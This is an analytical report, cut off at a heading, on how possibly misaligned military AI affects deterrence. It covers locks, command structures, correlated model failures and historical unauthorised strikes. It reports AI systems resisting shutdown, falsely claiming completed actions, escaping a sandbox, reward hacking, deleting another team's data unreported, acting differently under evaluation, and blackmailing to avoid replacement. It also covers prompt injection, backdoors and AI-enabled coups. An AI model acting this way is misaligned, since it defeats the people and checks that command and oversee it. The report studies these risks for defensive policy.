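# Deterrence when military AI may not be reliably aligned to its own state

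## Deterrence, and what changes when the forces may not obey

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The practice is ancient, but its modern theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons and neither could build a reliable defence. A state that cannot block an attack can still deter one by threatening to retaliate, provided the adversary believes the threat. Because deterrence depends on this belief, a government that is bluffing can succeed, and one with a huge arsenal can fail if its rival thinks it would never dare to use it.

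Strategists therefore care about credibility, which is how likely the adversary thinks the state is to carry out its threat. Nuclear threats have always been hard to make credible, because a government whose cities have already been destroyed gains little by destroying someone else's, and the adversary can work that out in advance. Deterrence also depends, less obviously, on assurance, the promise that the blow will not fall if the adversary holds back. An adversary that expects to be attacked just as readily when it holds back has no reason to do so.

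A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear first strike. States put missiles on submarines mainly to secure this ability, since an attacker cannot easily find them. When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither gains much by going first. The result is strategic stability, meaning that neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability can break down if one side fears losing its weapons by waiting, or if it thinks the other will attack whatever it does.

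All of this assumes that armed forces strike when ordered to and hold fire otherwise. Nuclear engineers call the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. Governments have centuries of experience with how well soldiers meet these demands, but very little with military AI, meaning AI that advises on, directs or carries out military action. The term covers both planning software that ranks targets for a staff officer and a drone that picks its own targets.

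Whether such systems will do what their commanders want is a question of alignment. In this report, an AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its own state's lawful command intends, even if that state is an aggressor. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a similarly narrow meaning. The Pentagon's AI office, the paper notes, defines alignment by whether models "represent human preferences or values", which leaves open whose they are.

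### Error, refusal, unbidden action and compromise

Forces run by AI can let their state down in four ways, and the labels sort them by where the fault lies.

An error is a failure by a system that has the right objective but executes it badly. CNAS gives two cases involving the Patriot, an American air-defence missile with a good deal of automation but no modern AI. In 1991 a fault in one battery's timing software kept it from firing at an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

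Refusal is an AI's failure, open or concealed, to carry out an authorised order. According to CNAS, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, showed a pronounced tendency to ignore instructions and resist shutdown, which is open refusal. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a civilian example of concealed refusal when it told users that it had performed actions it had not performed. A commander would probably prefer open refusal, because an officer who knows that an order was not carried out can turn to another unit.

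Unbidden action is a use of force by an AI that no authorised person ordered. The closest recent example involved no weapons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a sealed computing environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. A month later, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

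An AI is compromised when an outsider or a disloyal insider controls or corrupts it. The simplest method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking material that the AI will read. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on tests by the security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would fall to a set of 15 different attacks at 94.3%, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A patient enemy could also use training to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular signal.

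Bugs, refusals and hacks are hard to tell apart from outside, because a missile that stays in its tube looks the same in each case. They need different remedies, though. Engineers can usually reduce errors by making a system more capable, but doing so may worsen misalignment, in which a system pursues an objective other than the intended one. CNAS points out that a targeting system that has learned to hit the wrong things will hit them more accurately after an upgrade.

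### When an AI has goals of its own

An AI can be said to have its "own goals" if it keeps steering towards an outcome that its command did not intend, even as circumstances change, and finds another way when somebody blocks the first. This describes the system's behaviour and need not imply that it is conscious. CNAS makes a similar distinction between unreliable and misaligned systems. An unreliable system makes mistakes it may later correct, while a misaligned one may take sustained actions that add up, and is more likely to work against attempts to correct it.

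A small experiment shows how such an objective can arise without anyone intending it. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Testing on the original courses would not have revealed this, because both goals produced the same behaviour there.

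The coin agent passes only the first half of the test. It consistently pursued the wrong thing, but it had no grasp of what its trainers wanted and did not try to hide what it was doing. A hypothetical military case that passes both halves is a ship-control AI whose training rewarded the ship's survival. When ordered towards the enemy, it reports an engine fault. One false report is probably an error. But if engineers clear the fault and the AI then reports a jammed rudder, and after that a navigation failure, and each report keeps the ship out of danger, its commanders should conclude that it has a goal different from theirs. Large language models can at least represent the idea of deceiving an overseer, which the coin agent could not, and in some experiments they have blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

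Having goals is a matter of degree on this account, and a single incident will seldom settle it.

### A condition for deterrence

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see what each failure does. Suppose an adversary is deciding whether to attack. Success would bring it a gain of B. If the defending state's forces strike it, it suffers a loss of L. It believes that they will strike with probability r if it attacks, and with probability q if it does not. Its expected results are then:

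- if it attacks: B − rL
- if it holds back: −qL

The adversary holds back when the second is at least as good as the first, so when −qL ≥ B − rL. Rearranged, that gives

**(r − q)L ≥ B**

The probability r corresponds to credibility, and q measures how far assurance has failed. What deters is the gap between them, multiplied by the damage. Take B = 40 and L = 100, so that the gap must be at least 0.4:

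| Case | r | q | (r − q)L | Result of attacking | Result of holding back | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable force | 0.9 | 0.01 | 89 | −50 | −1 | holds |
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0 | 35 | +5 | 0 | fails |
| Unbidden action | 0.9 | 0.55 | 35 | −50 | −55 | fails |

Deterrence fails by the same margin in the last two rows, but for opposite reasons. When the AI is likely to refuse, the adversary attacks because it expects to profit. When the AI is likely to strike without orders, the adversary expects to lose heavily by attacking but does so because waiting looks slightly worse. Making the state's forces more likely to retaliate would not address this second failure, because r is already 0.9 and the problem is q.

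Raising L to 115 would satisfy the condition in both rows (0.35 × 115 = 40.25). In the third row, however, the adversary would then hold back while facing a 55% chance of a worse blow. Meeting the condition therefore means that the adversary prefers restraint, but peace may still be unlikely.

It also takes a fairly large failure to break deterrence in this example. With q at 0.01, r could fall from 0.9 to 0.41 before deterrence failed. If L is the destruction of a country, say 1,000 against the same gain of 40, a gap of 0.04 between r and q is enough, and a retaliatory force that refused most of the time would still deter. The danger is greater when the adversary's gain is close to its expected punishment, as it might be in a conventional war over territory. With B = 85 and L = 100, the reliable force in the first row barely deters, and deterrence fails if r drops by five percentage points.

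The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes equal losses in both cases, although a stray strike by one drone squadron would do far less damage than full retaliation. If the adversary lost only 30 from the unordered strike, the third row would come out at 90 − 16.5 = 73.5, and deterrence would hold comfortably. The model also treats the adversary as a single actor that cares only about average outcomes, chooses once, and cannot negotiate or wait. The two probabilities must cover the same period, and a q of 0.55 makes sense only for an acute crisis or a badly broken system. Finally, r combines the chances that the weapons survive the first strike, the leaders order retaliation, and the machines carry out the order.

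r and q are also the adversary's beliefs, so a false rumour of a defect can do a lot of harm to deterrence, while a real defect that nobody suspects does none until war begins.

### How far armed forces now rely on frontier AI

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has gone furthest in public. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the department ordered the whole organisation to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Project Grant, aims to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The unclassified text does not mention nuclear weapons,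 but the strategy also has a classified annex.

Under the heading of speed, the memorandum tells commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The position is defensible, since an army that waits for perfect systems may lose to one that does not, and a force too slow to respond also has a low r. But a state would find out how imperfect the alignment is through testing and certification, and the Department of War listed both among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". It also set up a monthly board with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute.

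Use has grown quickly. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, opened in December 2025, and by September 2026 it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The same month, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini for a workforce of 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Most of this use is presumably office work, but The Decoder reports that uses range from routine tasks to military planning and combat operations. China's People's Liberation Army is also looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS.

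Refusal has already come up in procurement. The Department of War told its buyers to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts and to avoid models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, partly over how to handle reliability and alignment. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were preparing to move all classified work off the company's models. Contract terms that remove a supplier's right to object do not by themselves remove a disposition to refuse that the model acquired in training.

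### What current tests show about alignment

The broadest recent measurements come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Across 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Results for models from the three developers that GenAI.mil offers span the entire range.

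Faisal describes a design with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. With so few runs, the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the small number of runs nor Gray Swan's business with developers can explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

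The scores also vary a lot between releases from one company. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer models' lower rates are encouraging, but such large changes are a problem for a department that wants each new model in service within 30 days of its public release. The department's r and q could shift with every update, so evidence about one month's model would be of little use in judging the next.

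Low scores also need some caution. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its counts of unprompted cheating as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss cases.

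A force made of many AI agents is also less reliable if its agents tend to fail together. Suppose a state has ten missile units and the AI in each has a 10% chance of refusing to fire. The chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion if the refusals are independent, but one in ten if all the units run the same model and respond alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found behaviour closer to the second case in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. These agents were passing automated checks on set tasks, and nobody knows whether a refusal to fire would spread in the same way, but the result is evidence against assuming that a large force is safe because it has many units.

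None of these percentages can be used as an estimate of r or q. Gray Swan's scenarios give an agent a job and a tempting shortcut, but they include no weapons, chain of command or enemy. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore shows a worrying disregard for limits, but this doesn't show how often it would ignore an order to launch or fire without one. The scores are also for publicly released models, whereas Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy versions tuned for military use. Finally, weapons are normally protected by locks, restricted access and human approval, so a misaligned model might be unable to act, although CNAS expects pressure to loosen these restrictions as models improve.

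Military settings could also make disobedience more likely, because war is full of deception and novelty, and a wrongly learned goal tends to surface under those conditions. CNAS found only limited research on whether military settings make models more prone to misbehave. A state that did measure how often its own weapons AI disobeys would have good reason to keep the figure secret, so its adversary would have to estimate r and q from public scores for civilian models, or from spies.

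## The demand that forces always act on orders and never without them

Nuclear planners have faced the always/never dilemma with human crews since the 1950s. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), a statement to the US Senate, Peter Feaver, the Duke University political scientist who named the dilemma, explained why each half matters. A rival who thinks one attack would disable the arsenal has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis, while a single accidental or unauthorised detonation could set off a wider war. In the condition (r − q)L ≥ B, "always" keeps r high and "never" keeps q low. But many measures that improve one make the other worse.

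### Control and command

Specialists use "positive control" for whatever makes weapons work on order, such as a hardened radio link to a submarine, and "negative control" for whatever prevents their use without an order, such as a lock on a warhead. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), links each to a style of command. Assertive command favours negative control by keeping the power to fire at the centre, so the weapons go unused if the centre can't communicate. Delegative command favours positive control by giving crews everything they need to fire, so they can still retaliate if an attacker destroys the capital.

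Narang thinks this pair of labels is too rigid, because every state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point and chooses only when. British submarine crews have it in peacetime. Pakistan probably keeps tight central control in peacetime but would hand over that ability early in a crisis, for fear that Indian attacks would cut its communications. China seems to wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike on its own territory. States guard these arrangements closely, so outsiders are partly guessing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article, similarly argues that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command apart from the state's wider nuclear posture.

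Narang also separates the ability to fire from the authority to do so. A British crew is able to fire but does not necessarily have the authority. An armed drone that picks its own targets is likewise able to fire as soon as somebody switches it on, whatever its instructions are.

### What locks, second keys and advance orders cost

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a combination lock inside a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, pieced together how it works from public sources. Recent codes have six or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. The exact mechanism is secret, but Bellovin's best guess is that the lock controls switches inside a tamper-resistant skin, which keep current from reaching the detonators until someone enters the code.

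President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, mainly because Washington did not fully trust the allies who hosted its weapons. American generals objected because they resented the suggestion that their own troops might be disloyal and feared that a lock would fail when the weapon was needed. According to Bellovin, they accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. A measure meant to ensure that weapons are never used without orders can therefore also give commanders something they want.

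But the generals' fear persisted. When the Air Force later fitted coded switches to its long-range missiles in the United States, it set the launch code to 00000000. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), Bellovin attributes much of the resistance to senior officers' dislike of Kennedy. Real codes came only after Bruce Blair took the matter to Congress.

The two-person rule required launch officers to turn two keys, several metres apart, within seconds of each other, so that one disturbed officer could not start a war. But either officer could also prevent a legitimate launch. If each independently refuses 10% of the time, the pair fails to fire 19% of the time. According to Bellovin, crews also worked out how one person could turn both keys. Feaver calls this pattern the paradox of control. The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to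 find workarounds, which the superiors may never hear about. The paradox matters for anyone planning to put locks on AI agents, because reward hacking is also a workaround.

Delegating authority in advance, by contrast, favours "always". In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to reach him. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, as Feaver and Geers (2017) recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. An enemy could no longer disarm the country by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines, and the arrangement cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war.

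But an advance order is useless if the commander still needs a code from the capital. The commander must therefore hold everything needed for a launch, and so could also issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone below. The state is relying on the commander's integrity. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them before they took off.

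A drone force that must keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio links is in much the same position as those commanders. Its owner can require a code for each strike and lose the use of the force under jamming, or let it strike on its own authority and depend on its alignment. Feaver and Geers thought the case for delegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, which must act fast and explode mostly over friendly territory. Their reasoning applies reasonably well to an AI that shoots down incoming missiles, although defensive fire can also kill friendly forces, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

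### When the subordinates are machines

Feaver told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago. American leaders had always thought this foolhardy, because people can catch mistakes as well as make them. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) asks what happens when armed forces give up that protection in all their operations.

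The argument starts from how an army carries out its commanders' intentions. When a general orders the capture of an island, officers at each level break the order into smaller ones, down to "steer this ship to these coordinates". This works because subordinates nearly always obey. But they keep a little independence. They can query an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. As a result, they do not automatically carry out a corrupt order from the top.

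Automation gradually removes the protection that human hesitation provides. The US Air Force is developing drones to fly alongside a crewed fighter, in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an instruction such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and decides how to divide up the work. If the process continues, one person will command a network that carries out any order without resistance. A hacker, a military plotter or a misaligned system that took over that position would control the whole force. Torges argues that the danger grows well before that extreme, because compromising five people or machines is much easier than compromising a thousand. Competition pushes states in this direction, since an automated force is faster and may be cheaper.

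Torges assumes for most of the argument that the machines are perfectly loyal, which current models are not. Their disobedience probably does not restore the protection lost when machines replace officers who can refuse orders. An officer's independence is valuable because it is selective. Good officers refuse orders to commit a massacre but obey orders to defend the country. A model that ignores one order in ten for reasons nobody understands makes the force less reliable without doing much to filter out bad orders.

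Nuclear forces are the furthest from Torges's end state. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, and the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. Conventional command has moved toward it faster. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used one company's model, Claude, through one platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. People still gave the orders, but much of their information came through that single channel.

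### Three safeguards, and who would resist them

Torges borrows the remedies from nuclear command. "Integrity of command" means that forces act only on genuine orders, which they verify cryptographically, and that engineers harden the systems that carry those orders. Torges expects commanders to want this because it protects their own control. The dispute over permissive action links (PALs) suggests that adoption won't be quite so easy. These locks protected the president's control, but the officers who had to use them set the code to zeros.

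Bellovin concludes from PALs that designers should find the one path that every use of the weapon must take, and block it there. This matters even more with AI, because a software check that the AI can alter will stop outsiders from forging orders but won't stop the AI from firing without them. A separate lock on the drone's weapon release that the AI cannot open would stop both. However, a lock cannot make an AI fire, so it does not prevent refusal.

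"Containment" limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids weaknesses that every unit shares. A state might give each drone squadron separate keys and different software, so that one hack compromises one squadron rather than the whole air force. Torges again thinks the incentives favor this, and for a head of government they do. But containment also gives up some of the coordination that made automation attractive. A general who wants one planner to direct ten squadrons at once, or an official who has to pay for several systems instead of one, has an obvious reason to object.

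"Soundness of command" is a check on the person at the top. It requires more than one party to commit the force, or lets subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Resistance to this check comes from the commander, who usually has to agree to it. Feaver noted in 2017 that proposals to make cabinet officials certify some launch orders raised constitutional questions about the president's powers. A leader who wants to seize power would also be unlikely to install machines that check whether orders are legal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders could replace soldiers with AI loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human supporters to seize power.

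Such checks need not weaken deterrence, even though a second signature takes time and an enemy could manipulate a legal test. A state could require two parties to approve starting a war but only one to approve answering an attack. Rivals who believed the state would follow this rule would have less reason to fear an unprovoked strike, so q would fall while r stayed about the same. The rule would depend on the state knowing whether an attack had begun.

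### Ten crews and ten copies

The case for containment rests partly on arithmetic. In the earlier example, each of the ten missile units has a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order. Here, each also has a 0.1% chance per year of firing without one. The table compares ten crews that fail independently with ten copies of one model that always behave alike.

| Outcome | Ten independent crews | Ten copies of one model |
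|---|---|---|
| All ten refuse | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Fewer than three fire when ordered | about 1 in 2.7 million | 10% |
| At least one fires unordered in a year | about 1% | 0.1% |
| All ten fire unordered in a year | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.1% |

On average, nine units in each force fire when ordered, and each force has one unordered firing per century, counting ten simultaneous firings as ten. Copying leaves these averages unchanged but makes the failures happen together. If three missiles are enough to deter the enemy, the crews will almost certainly deliver them when ordered, while the copies will do so nine times in ten.

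A 90% chance that the forces obey would by itself be enough in most of the earlier examples. The greater worry is that the copies of a model all fail for the same reason, which an enemy might discover and exploit, whereas ten crews with different weaknesses have no shared flaw to exploit. If the model refuses orders whenever a certain kind of radar picture appears, an enemy who learns this can attack at that moment, and the chance of refusal rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

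The copies act without orders a tenth as often, but whether that makes them preferable depends on how the victim would respond. If a single stray nuclear missile would bring full retaliation, ten are not much worse than one, so the rarer failure is better. With conventional drones, more frequent single strikes may be better, because a government might accept an apology for one strike but would probably take ten at once for the start of a war.

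Real forces lie somewhere between the two columns. Copies of a model receive different sensor readings and may respond differently. Human crews share training, doctrine and rumours, so they aren't fully independent.

### Whether better AI would ease the dilemma

A lock stops a thief, but it also stops a legitimate commander who has lost the code. An AI that could tell real orders from false ones, and real attacks from false alarms, would not have this drawback. It could more reliably fire when it should and hold back when it shouldn't, raising r and lowering q together. This argument is right in principle, and it is the best reason to hope that the dilemma will become milder.

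Much of the problem of verifying orders is already solved without AI, because cryptography can show that a message came from someone holding the right key, though not whether that person is acting under threat, has lost their mind or is staging a coup. An AI judging these things needs permission to refuse orders. A misaligned one could use that permission for its own ends while giving a respectable legal reason, so greater skill at judging orders helps only if the system is aligned.

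Recognising attacks is hard because real ones are rare. Suppose that one in a million suspicious signals reaching a warning system comes from a real attack, and that the system catches 99% of real attacks but mistakes one harmless signal in 10,000 for an attack. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Even if an AI made a tenth as many false alarms, about 91% of its alarms would still be false. An enemy would also try to make its attacks look harmless, perhaps with an AI just as good.

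In 2026, during the war with Iran, an entirely false intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were in the air before anyone found the mistake (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Nobody has said publicly how the analyst used the AI, so the case is not proof that the model performed badly. It does show how a confident machine-made assessment can lead people to act on it. Keating attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and to overlook problems it has not flagged.

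The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, raises a similar fear about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a single missile alarm. It suggests that a modern AI aid might have shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. A good aid might equally have identified the satellite fault. Which outcome is more likely depends on testing, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that testing may be the weak point. Earlier safety reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately validate them. These assumptions may not hold for AI, and there are few real nuclear attacks to test it on.

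### What different models would and would not cure

Using several models instead of ten copies of one works well against a fault in a single product. If an enemy corrupts one company's update, only the units running that company's model are affected. But if each unit simply runs a different model, the yearly chance of some unordered strike goes back to the crews' 1%, because any of the ten models could fail separately.

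A state could instead put several models in each unit and make them vote. With the failure rates used above, and assuming that the models fail independently:

| Rule for firing | Refuses a genuine order | Fires unordered in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 10% | 0.1% |
| Two models must agree | 19% | 1 in a million |
| Either of two is enough | 1% | 0.2% |
| Two out of three must agree | 2.8% | about 3 in a million |

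The two-model rules reproduce the old dilemma because each improves one column and worsens the other, while the two-out-of-three rule improves both. If the models were independent, this rule would avoid much of the dilemma and take fairly few resources.

The evidence suggests that different models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are old now, but the trend gives little reason to expect that progress will make errors more varied. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the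 forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggested overlapping training data and similar training methods and architecture as causes.

Suppose refusals were correlated to the same degree, with a shared cause behind eight of the ten percentage points (a correlation of about 0.78). The two-out-of-three rule would then refuse 8.1% of genuine orders instead of 2.8%, only slightly better than a single model's 10%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the correlation comes from forecasting errors rather than refusals.

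*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such measurements depend on the baseline a researcher chooses. Many models get hard questions wrong, so some shared errors are expected, and the baseline determines how many look excessive. The distinction matters less to a commander, because the vote fails if all three models misjudge a confusing battle, whether the cause is their common training or the difficulty of the situation.

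Human officers could break the tie, provided they have not all relied on the same system for their picture of the battle. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that reliance on shared models gradually reduces the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss.

Using different models also doesn't protect against bad information that reaches all of them. Keating reports that outdated data probably led to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children, although Maven's role remains unclear. Three different models working from the same outdated record could easily have all voted for the same target.

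## Unauthorised action and refused orders in past crises

Several states have gone through crises in which officers exceeded or ignored their orders. Because no state has yet gone through a crisis with forces run mostly by AI, these cases are the closest thing to a test of how disloyal forces affect deterrence.

*Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson, 2025) classified 251 conquests and annexations by great powers since 1816. In 55 of them, or 22%, people on the spot acted without authority from the capital. The most recent of the 55 was Japan's conquest of Manchuria.

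### Mukden, 1931

In 1931 Japan kept a garrison called the Kwantung Army, about 10,400 men, in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China where Japan ran a railway. The cabinet in Tokyo wanted to settle its disputes with China by negotiation. But two of the garrison's staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted the whole region for its raw materials, which they thought Japan would need in a coming war with the West.

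Rumours of a plot reached Tokyo, and on 15 September the War Ministry sent a general to stop it. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled a warning, so the plotters brought their attack forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day the general was due. Itagaki had the general taken to dinner, where he passed out. A few hours later a lieutenant set off a charge on the railway outside Mukden. The plotters blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks, and by the next afternoon the Kwantung Army held two cities.

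The cabinet met at eight that morning and decided to contain the fighting, but the war minister did not pass on the order until six in the evening. The army ignored it, and later ignored an instruction to keep out of northern Manchuria. By February 1932 it had conquered all of Manchuria.

Foreign officials disagreed about who was responsible. On 22 September the American minister in China reported planned aggression by Japan and found no sign that minor officials were to blame, according to ibiblio's *Japanese Conquest of Manchuria 1931-1932*. The same day, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson gave the Japanese ambassador a note (ibiblio, *Memorandum Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador*, 1931). Stimson was confident that Tokyo had not intended this, but still held Japan largely responsible for putting it right because its forces were in control. Anderson thinks Washington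 and London reacted more mildly because they knew the Japanese cabinet had lost control of its army.

The mild foreign response probably helped the plotters. The cabinet had argued for restraint because it feared Soviet intervention and economic sanctions, and its argument weakened when neither came. The public and the press cheered the army on, while officers in Tokyo plotted coups and assassinations. The cabinet fell in December, the army set up a puppet state in March 1932, and the Japanese government recognised it in September. Ishiwara received a medal and an early promotion. Newman's *Henry L. Stimson and the Japanese Dilemma, 1931-32* describes how Stimson moved from supporting Japan's civilian leaders against the army to leading the moral condemnation of Japan. By then the conquest was complete.

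The prospect of sanctions frightened the cabinet, which wanted to withdraw, but not the officers in Manchuria, who controlled the troops. This contradicts the usual assumption in deterrence theory that a threat which restrains a government will also restrain its army.

### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. Soviet troops manning anti-aircraft missiles there had orders to hold fire unless under attack, although HistoryNet reports that some commanders thought they could shoot if they sensed an attack coming. On 27 October two generals in Havana, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, were tracking an American U-2 spy plane. They could not reach their superior, General Issa Pliyev, so Grechko himself gave the order to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed its pilot.

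President Kennedy's advisers heard the news while working out how to answer two conflicting Soviet offers. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that Kennedy took it as an escalation. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that he did not know how to interpret it, and John McCone, the head of the CIA, spoke of "a new order". U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official, was apparently the speaker who argued that an undisciplined Cuban crew might fire by itself, but that when a Russian crew fired it was "not any accident".

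Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 on 27 October 1962. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK* (1962), sent the next day under a code name, Soviet defence minister Malinovsky told their commander, Pliyev, that he had been "too hasty". The American argument had wrongly assumed that well-trained troops do only what their government wants.

Earlier in the same meeting, Kennedy's advisers had heard evidence that this assumption could be wrong. An American U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigation error, and Soviet fighters had taken off to meet it, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Kennedy said of that flight that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", as quoted by the National Security Archive (2022). Vice-President Lyndon Johnson did worry about "some crazy Russian captain" pulling a trigger,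 but he was talking about future flights.

The shot brought an American attack closer. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to bomb the missile site the next day and put this to the other chiefs. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record that they opposed hitting a single site but still wanted a full air attack by 29 October, followed by an invasion. Kennedy waited, but the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records him saying at nine that evening that the United States should destroy the anti-aircraft sites if its planes came under fire again the next day and if he knew the outcome of the UN's talks with the Russians. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Kennedy's brother Robert told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the military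 was demanding to answer fire with fire.

The shot raised q in the condition (r − q)L ≥ B. The Soviet Union wanted to deter an American attack on Cuba, and its forces had killed an American who was only taking photographs, which made American restraint look less worthwhile. A second unauthorised shot might have ended that restraint. But the shock also gave both sides a reason to hurry. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, and the transcripts' editors note a common belief that the shootdown frightened Washington into finding a settlement.

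### Submarine B-59, the same day

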